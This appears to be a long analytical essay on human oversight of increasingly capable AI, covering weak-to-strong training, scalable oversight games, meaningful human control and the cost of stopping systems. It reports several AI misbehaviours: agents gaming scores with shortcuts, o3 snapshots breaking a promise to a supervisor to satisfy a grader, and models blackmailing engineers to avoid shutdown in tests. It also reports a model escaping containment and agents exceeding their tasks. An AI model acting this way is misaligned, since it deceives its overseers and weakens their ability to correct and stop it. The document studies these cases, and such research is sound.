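Weak-to-strong training aims to produce a system that does better than its overseer's judgments, rather than to improve those judgments. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on weaker models' answers, some of which were wrong. The strong models usually became more accurate than the weaker ones. A strong model may already have learned a good deal about a task, so the answers can show it what it should do without teaching it all the weaker model's mistakes.

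Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the same strong model scores 70% when trained on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

AI agents have recently become very good at inventing such methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model to teach another, with about eight times as many parameters, to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and recovered 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

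Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and found no improvement they could distinguish from chance. On other tasks, the agents found shortcuts that gave high scores without using the teacher's answers. Wen and colleagues could spot these shortcuts because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

Even if weak-to-strong training recovered the full performance gap, an overseer acting as the teacher couldn't tell whether a strong student that disagreed was correcting a mistake or making one. Researchers can calculate how much of the gap was recovered only if they have the correct answers. The training may therefore give people work that serves their purposes better, but it doesn't help them judge whether a particular piece of work does.

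### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as the gap in ability between a system and its less capable overseer grows. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

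AI models then played four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the debater who is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behavior in a program, and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping a company's control. Engels and colleagues rated every model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in each game, and compared these ratings with its general rating.

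General ability helped the two sides by different amounts. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at beating them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the model hiding the behavior more than it helped the inspector, mainly because stronger models more often wrote hidden code that worked. Their working code was no harder to detect.

| Game | Estimated success when the system is 400 points stronger |
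|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight by debate was barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates. Debate's apparent lead over the other games is misleading because a player acting at random would almost never win those.

These estimates already include the best use of chaining, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next overseer, and so on up to the system that people want to control, so every step has to succeed.

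Whether this helps depends on which side the game favors. Suppose a system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and an extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game on either side. The formulas of Engels and colleagues then give these chances of success:

| With equally able players, the game favors | One step of 800 points | Four steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer, by 800 points | 50% | 88% |
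| Neither side | 1% | 0.3% |

In the top row, a single step cancels the overseer's whole advantage. With four smaller steps, the overseer is 600 points ahead at each step and wins 97% of the time, so it has an 88% chance of winning all four. In the bottom row, the overseer is the weaker player at every step, so a longer chain only gives it more chances to fail. Chaining can therefore help only when overseers already have an advantage.

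The study is a first attempt and has large gaps. Researchers told the models to act as opponents, but a system with its own goals might behave differently. The calculations also treat the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next one more likely to fail. No people took part as overseers. In a real chain, people would directly judge only the first model, then rely on models they could not judge to assess stronger ones.

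### Better judgment or dependence

Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that people have long relied on instruments to detect what they could not see. When Galileo reported moons around Jupiter in 1610, some scholars suspected that the telescope was producing false images. He let doubters use it to look at distant buildings, which they could also inspect up close. People can likewise test an AI assistant on questions whose answers they know before they use it on other questions. The councillor is an even better case, because she didn't have to trust the debaters about the definition after they found the page and she read it herself.

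Unlike a telescope, an AI assistant trained on a judge's approval may learn what will convince the judge. People can also stop judging and accept what the assistant tells them. They may not notice, because the results can still look like successful oversight.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, so they are right 70% of the time. A model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they will be right 85% of the time, which is better than either alone, but they will not have judged any of the model's answers. If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of them, they will copy every answer and be right as often as the model.

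In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest that this strategy explains part of the success Bowman's team reported in 2022. They reanalyzed the conversations and found that people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it is not the pattern one would expect if people had been catching the model's mistakes by questioning it.

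Recchia and colleagues also tested for deference directly. They paid 106 people to each answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually, but not always, right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

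GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

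The participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so they were not completely credulous. GPT-4 is also old by now, and Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate. Still, the participants had time, money and internet access, but could not improve on GPT-4's answers, a quarter of which were wrong.

When people defer to AI assistants to judge AI work, much of the control passes to whoever trains the assistants. If a council buys an AI system and the assistants that check it from the same company, one flaw in the company's training could affect them all. Using assistants from several companies would help, though models from different developers sometimes make the same mistake.

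A few kinds of experiment could show whether people are judging or deferring:

- Researchers can compare people who have an assistant with a simple rule of always accepting its answer. People who are really judging should beat the rule, mainly by rejecting the assistant's wrong answers.
- They can secretly replace the assistant with a misleading one, on questions with known answers. People who check its claims should notice that something is wrong, while people who defer will follow it into error. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar in training, with a weakened AI judge and a critic they had told to mislead it, and the judge believed errors that the critic had made up.
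- They can make the questions harder and the system stronger while the people stay the same. If accuracy falls toward the assistant's own, people have probably stopped adding anything.

The evidence so far suggests that AI help extends people's judgment when it leads them to something they can check, such as a sentence in a contract. Officials deciding on a thirty-year plan could get some help of this kind. For example, a debate might narrow to whether the freight forecast counts a factory that closed last year, which the officials could look up. But the debaters might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether cheaper electricity now is worth lower pensions later. They could explain what people would give up under each choice, but the officials would have to decide which they wanted.

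## Meaningful human control and the goals systems pursue

Officials who choose cheaper electricity over higher pensions still need a planner that acts on their choice. If they cannot follow its work, they need to know whether it is pursuing what they want and who will answer for the plan if it goes wrong. Philosophers have built a theory of control around these two concerns that does not require anyone to operate the machine.

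The theory of meaningful human control began as a campaign phrase. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks about weapons that select their own targets, although governments had not agreed on a definition.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control. They rejected the idea that a person's involvement is enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved in the process, but knows too little to control it.

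### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia might see someone lying hurt in the street and know that they ought to help, but still be unable to go outside, because their way of deciding does not respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

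Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide and act, and from this they derive two conditions for controlling it.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To test for it, people have to ask what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One example is a program that sorts photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It does well, but only because most of the wolves in its photos were standing in snow. If someone shows it a husky in the snow, it answers "wolf" because it is tracking the snow.

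Tracking requires more than the congruence in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an agent who happens to prefer the same project as his boss might keep recommending it after she changes her mind.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for how it is used, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

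A person can meet these conditions well before the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive home. Similarly, people can control a machine through decisions they made earlier and far away. Roorda, who has written on NATO's targeting process, argued that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon without approving each attack if they follow proper procedures when they decide to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the principle but doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander may not understand the weapon well enough to apply them.

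Designers can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give such cars their own lanes.

### From turning the wheel to getting home

People have many reasons for what they do, and these can conflict. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) ranks these reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver may steer right to leave the highway, so that she can get home, sleep well and do a good job the next day. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home is a more distal one. The norms and values of a whole society, such as the duty to help accident victims, are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually broader, and they affect behavior through the proximal ones.

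Only the relative order of intentions and purposes matters, not how long they take to affect the system. Someone steering a rover on Mars has to wait about 14 minutes for the signal to arrive, but the intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the purpose of the mission.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a truck crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it did respond to his proximal intentions. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the truck and could not tell that he was in no position to take over. It therefore could not respond to his inaction by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Better automation would have given him more control because, as they put it, "more automation can promote better satisfaction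 of the tracking criterion".

They suggest that a car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Two invented cases show how this rule works. Lucy distrusts her autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. She intended to drive straight on, but she also intended to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck, sees it, and tries to drive past because he is tired. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help.

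Unlike Lucy's car, John's car doesn't give its driver what he wanted, but it still counts as being under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of the lawmakers who require drivers to help. A system can therefore be under human control without being under its user's control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that a society that cared more about individual freedom could replace their rule with one that gave drivers more say.

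### Designing for control

Engineers need something more specific than tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that they can design for. One of its test cases is a system that scores job applicants' recorded interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score, and nobody receives an explanation of how the system calculated the scores. To come under meaningful human control, the system would need the four properties.

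- The designers and the employer define where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can. They might decide, for example, that it should not score applicants whose facial expressions are affected by a disability.
- The people and the system work with compatible ideas of the task. If the employer and the applicants mean different things by "creativity", and the system measures something else again, its scores will not respond to anyone's reasons.
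- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who just signs the system's list has the authority to hire anyone on it but not much ability to tell who is good.
- The system's actions are linked to people who know they are responsible. Whoever sets the passing score should realize at the time that it will cost some people a job, and a rejected applicant should later be able to find out who set it.

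None of these properties limits how much of the work the machine does. The theory therefore gives Shneiderman's independence claim its best philosophical support. That claim needs a concept of control that does not shrink by definition whenever a machine takes over another decision, and tracking and tracing provide one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that high levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility". Their account also makes sense of Shneiderman's examples, such as anti-lock brakes, which do not follow the exact pressure of the driver's foot but respond to the driver's wish to stop without skidding.

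The theory also allows for superhuman performance, since neither condition requires a person to be better than the machine at its task. An AI system that planned better than any official could, in principle, respond to the officials' reasons more faithfully than a committee of their own staff would.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. The planner must therefore serve the officials' ends, and somebody must be able to show that it does.

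### Changing the goals of the thirty-year plan

The officials who order the thirty-year plan can state their aims. The AI system that writes the plan is better than any person at finding ways to achieve those aims, but nobody can assess the ways it chooses.

The officials can test for tracking by changing their aims. If they tell the system that pensions matter more than they said before, the next plan should put more money into pensions. Repeating this a hundred times with different aims would quickly expose a planner that was ignoring them, and the officials would not need to understand any of the plans.

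The test covers only changes that the officials can see. They can see that the pension budget has gone up, but not whether pensioners will be better off in 25 years. A planner that had learned to write plans officials like would pass as easily as one that served the pensioners. A photo of a husky could expose the program that looked for snow, but the officials would have no similar way to check the planner.

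A planner that follows stated aims may also neglect aims that nobody thought to state. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that handles a research leader's email. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so after a week most of the people it has turned away are students. The research leader cares a great deal about teaching them but never told the agent.

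To deal with this, Baum and colleagues want people to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, people inspect the pattern of the agent's actions and revise the agenda. The research leader would look at the week's declined meetings, notice that some were with students, and add a line about supervision.

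This looks like a good way to make an agent respond to distal reasons without approving its every move. It works for email because a person can easily review a week of declined meetings, and a neglected student can still get an appointment afterwards. But the officials might not see a pattern until the ports were built. Baum and colleagues accept that people should put off using a high-risk agent if they can't inspect its work in this way.

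Another dispute is whether the system should track what people want or what they have good reason to want. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues for the second, holding that the system must track normative reasons, which count in favor of an action whether or not anyone is moved by them. On this view, a superhuman planner that knew better than anyone what was good for the country could overrule officials on everything and still meet the tracking condition, so long as it was right. It would be odd to call this human control, even if it were good government.

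Veluwenkamp himself raises a related problem. On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, everyone has the same normative reasons. A system that tracked those reasons would not be tracking any particular person, so tracking could not help identify who was responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. The research leader has to look after her students because she is their supervisor, and officials have duties to the public because of their office. Baum and colleagues thus explain whose reasons the planner should follow, but the officials would still have to find out whether it was following them.

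### Do machines without desires do as they are told?

Jakob Nielsen, a veteran expert on software usability, expects superintelligence, or AI that does everything better than the most talented people, around 2030. He used to believe that people would keep an advantage in judgment, meaning the ability to guide AI's work and pick the best of its options. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) now expects AI to take over judgment as well. He still thinks people will stay in charge, because they will keep agency, which is deciding what AI should do.

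He argues that lions and people both want to eat, dominate and reproduce because billions of years of evolution gave them those drives, and that AI lacks them because engineers designed it. He writes, "AI has no desires, so it will do what it is told." No person will ever again beat the best AI at chess, but he thinks this doesn't matter.

If Nielsen is right, tracking should be easy, because a planner would have no goals that compete with the officials' goals. He is right that there is no reason to assume an AI system wants what animals want. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades without trying to dominate anyone. But a system without animal drives may still not do what it is told, because training strengthens whatever earned a good score, and that may differ from what people meant. This happened with the program that sorted wolves from huskies, even though it had no desires.

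His division of labor has another weakness. If AI both does the work and judges it, people can choose the goal but have to trust the AI's judgment that the goal has been reached.

### A promise to a supervisor

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to get high scores behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want.

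*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

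The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 and had received no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which they broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot usually did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The effect of changing its beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, where the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. The models' behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

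They used documents because telling a model what the grader wants might not work. The model might not believe the claim, or it might recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

This experiment is very close to a test of tracking. Højmark and colleagues changed what each party wanted and observed whose wishes the model's behavior followed, without needing to understand the model's inner workings. The result counts against Nielsen, because the snapshots had no evolved drives and still broke a promise that, according to the information they had, their developers wanted them to keep.

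The study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader, but not how often the models people use do so. OpenAI did not release these snapshots, o3 is now an old model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

A serious worry about a superhuman planner is that it might aim at its graders' approval. Such a planner would do well wherever somebody could check its work. But the officials using it need it most for the parts nobody can check, and there its aim would give it no reason to serve them.

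### Whether good training carries over

Developers also train models to behave well and hope that the training will carry over to situations it did not cover. Earlier Anthropic research found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike facing a dilemma oneself.

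The reasoning in the training examples seems to have mattered. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on answers that included ethical deliberation cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 3%, while training on the same answers without the deliberation cut it only to 15%. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the advice also worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

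This is encouraging for anyone who wants a planner's aims to hold up in new circumstances. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Some methods carry over much better than others, but developers can't yet count on any of them. Kutasov and colleagues measured their largest improvement on fictional dilemmas where blackmail is obviously wrong. Nobody can give a planner a similar test on whether to build a second port, because nobody knows the right answer.

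The officials can't settle the matter by asking the planner, either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model it had studied often called an attack harmful when asked, yet carried it out. A planner could likewise describe perfectly what the officials want and still write a plan that does something else.

A superhuman planner might well track its users' reasons, but at present those users could show this only for the parts of its work they can judge. That falls short of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require.

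### Who could answer for the plan?

Tracing does not require anyone to follow the planner's every step, just as scientists can justifiably trust a reliable simulation without following each of its calculations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to research and takes tracing to mean understanding a system's behavior by the standards of the discipline. On this view, a chemist who uses machine learning needs to know how well its results meet the standards of chemistry.

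Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the weapon can operate within the laws of war in that location, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. This is a lot to ask of a busy general, but engineers and staff can investigate every item.

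A similar list for the thirty-year plan would have to include the plan's possible effects on the country by year twenty, which by assumption nobody can work out. The engineers know how they trained the system, the economists know about pensions, and the minister knows that voters will hold her responsible. Like the programmers and commanders, each understands only part of what they need to, and here even their combined knowledge would leave out the plan's most important effects.

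In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap that machines that learn may create, in which nobody can be held responsible for a serious harm. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The makers and users of such a machine may be unable to foresee or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense either.

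One reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver. The minister knows that she doesn't understand the plan when she adopts it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. A minister who adopts a plan that nobody can assess is in a similar position. This reply is convincing if she was reckless, but weaker if she took every reasonable precaution and had good evidence that the system's plans usually turned out better than her own staff's.

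Baum and colleagues address that case by separating answerability from blame. The research leader may have written a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, yet the agent could still leak a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. They think she still owes the people affected an explanation. She can justify what she did, or admit that the agenda had a gap and give an excuse for it. If either holds up, there is no reason to blame her. They call this duty to explain strict moral answerability because it does not depend on fault.

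The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that they could have responded earlier, by taking precautions against harms of that kind. The company that built the agent may also owe an explanation, without reducing what the research leader owes. On this view, several people may be fully answerable for a harm where critics had feared that nobody would be.

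The argument shows that somebody can owe an explanation even when nobody is at fault. But owing one does not give a person more control. The minister can explain why she adopted the plan, but if the second port stands empty, she may be no better able than anyone else to say why the system proposed the port. Baum and colleagues themselves warn of an illusion of control, in which an organization writes agendas and files inspection records to satisfy a regulator while the agent carries on as before.

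The rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, suggests a fairer division of responsibility. The minister can set the aims, forbid some measures, decide whether to use the planner, and respond when early results come in. She should answer for how she does these things. The developers should answer for what they claimed about the system and how they tested it. Even then, nobody can fully answer for whether the plan was good.

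### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in areas such as education and the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The EU has postponed these obligations until December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

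Tracing requires roughly that overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations, which they could do even if they can't follow its reasoning. Interpreting its output correctly may be much harder if the output is a superhuman plan. Article 14 has no direct counterpart to tracking. The Act separately requires accuracy and robustness, but a system could be accurate on every test because it was good at pleasing graders.

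Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 is a poor fit for AI agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behavior as it happens and can halt or reverse what it does. They also find a gap in the duties the Act assigns. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build in oversight measures or specify them for its customers. The customers must assign competent people to oversight, but the Act does not clearly require them to carry out all the specified measures.

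Baum and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that writing an agenda beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards can qualify as oversight under the Act, which asks for oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act may well permit this, but if Gardhouse and colleagues are right about the gap, it does little to ensure that customers do it. Many AI agents also fall outside the high-risk category, possibly including a government's planning system.

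Rules for weapons are at a much earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

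The drafters will have to take a position on whether control requires a person to decide on each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that it does, and that the decision must come shortly before the attack. That rule would place any weapon that chose its own moment to fire outside human control, however well it performed. A rule based on tracking and tracing could treat the same weapon as under control if it reliably responded to its commander's reasons and the commander understood its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that existing robots would fail this standard on a real battlefield, where a weapon has to tell civilians from civilians who have taken up arms. They allowed that a future weapon could meet it if commanders had the right training and used the weapon only in suitable operations.

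## Keeping the power to stop and limit systems

People need to understand less to stop a system than to judge its work. They don't have to find the right answer or be sure that the system's answer is wrong, since a reasonable suspicion can be enough reason to stop. A commander who loses confidence in an autonomous weapon can recall it without knowing whether its next attack would have been lawful. Officials can decline to start the next stage of a thirty-year plan even if they can't tell whether it beats the alternatives.

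They still need a reason to act, time to act on it, a mechanism that works and a tolerable way to carry on afterwards.

### A trading firm, a mosquito and a hospital

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, where old code began buying and selling huge numbers of shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff also had no quick way to stop the trading. In trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven good servers. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

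Nobody needed to understand the trades to see that they should stop. A rule that halted the program after it lost $5 million would have worked. Trading firms can use such a rule because they can usually stop trading for an hour without much harm.

An irreversible action is harder to stop in time, because nothing visibly goes wrong until it is too late. Suppose an AI system designs a mosquito whose altered genes would spread through wild populations and prevent them from carrying malaria, and it recommends releasing the insects. Before the release, people can keep the insects locked up and take as long as they like to decide. Afterwards, they can't get the insects back. They therefore have to foresee the consequences of a release, or refuse it if they can't. Refusing could mean more deaths, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, but people could still run more tests and release the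 mosquitoes next year.

In a hospital, the hard part of stopping an AI system is caring for patients without it. Suppose the system assigns beds, schedules operations and orders drugs. Nurses would notice a missing drug and often have time to react, and the off-switch might work perfectly, but staff would then have to do the system's work themselves. Ireland's health service faced this problem in May 2021, when criminals infected its computers with ransomware. It shut down all its IT systems, and staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals canceled many appointments, and the service did not finish restoring its servers until September. It coped because staff could still run a ward without computers. After 15 years with an AI system in charge, fewer people might know how to do that, and the hospital might employ fewer staff.

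A little arithmetic shows why the cost of stopping matters so much. Suppose a system will do harm H if a suspicion about it is correct, stopping it would prevent that harm, and stopping costs S. If the suspicion has probability p of being correct, stopping is worthwhile when

pH > S.

If H is 100 and S is 1, people should stop the system when they are more than 1% sure that something is wrong. If S is 50, they have to be more than 50% sure. Overseers can therefore decide to stop a system they barely understand only while stopping it causes little loss. As that loss grows, they need better evidence to justify stopping, until they again have to make the kind of judgment they could not make in the first place.

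### OpenAI's September pause

AI developers had several occasions to stop their own systems in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company handles its most advanced models from training to release. OpenAI does not yet think alignment alone can prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on being able to notice problems and stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

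On September 20, an OpenAI research model that should have been offline sent a question to an outside chatbot while working on a training task. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned the research model's training run and planned to start a new one.

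Staff could tell something was wrong without following the model's research, because it had contacted a chatbot when it should not have been able to contact anything. Such a clear rule gives people a reason to act even if the system knows far more than they do. The reason to act was less obvious in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. An internal service that the models were misusing became unstable and went down on July 4. OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞.

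OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system goes down. If this works as described, it is a good mechanism, though only for OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide, and in September the model kept running for hours after a person had seen the alert. For some systems, even 35 seconds is too long. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital would have lost about $6 million in that time.

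OpenAI's pause, in which it lost eleven days and a training run, is good evidence that a company will give up some research time when it has a clear reason. It is much weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had built their work around, because no outside customer depended on the model OpenAI stopped.

During a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, AI agents took action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By October 1 it had made the changes and could resume most of its work. Like OpenAI, the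 institute stopped before it had worked out how to prevent a repeat, which is possible when a delay does little damage.

### Control without anyone who understands the whole

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a strong case that institutions can keep control of a system even if no individual understands it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things in the world, and organizations decide how much of that power to grant. For example, a hospital scheduling system without permission to order opioids cannot order too many of them, however capable it is.

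Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between approving every action and trusting the system. Auditors can test it before a hospital adopts it and at intervals afterwards. The hospital can restrict its permissions to what the job requires, and monitors can call in a person when it behaves unusually. Fail-safes can put it into a safe state when something breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of such control, much as factory workers went from lifting things by hand to running the machines that do it.

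Other industries already work this way. If the S&P 500 index of US shares falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon, the stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They did this four times in March 2020, without needing to know whether the sellers were right. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have good commercial reasons to keep control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They think regulators can strengthen those reasons. In 2023, California suspended the permits of the self-driving taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the following year.

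Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to greatly outperform trained people on relatively few real-world tasks. AI's results in mathematics and in choosing experiments make that harder to believe as a general claim. But restricted permissions limit the damage a system can do, whether it is mediocre or superhuman, as long as it can't find a way around them.

Audits are less dependable, because a system may behave differently outside the setting where it was audited. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An audit conducted only at Anthropic would have missed these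 failures.

Auditors can reduce the problem by watching a system continuously. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company. The organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that public regulators have the expertise or money to supervise AI agents closely, or suitable tools to intervene in what the agents do.

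### When an off-switch costs too much to use

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep a good many people reasonably content.

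If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people, and people will lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their deliberate influence may weaken too, because the companies that gain most from AI can spend more on lobbying governments and persuading voters. Competition pushes companies and countries to keep adopting AI, since any that hold back may fall behind.

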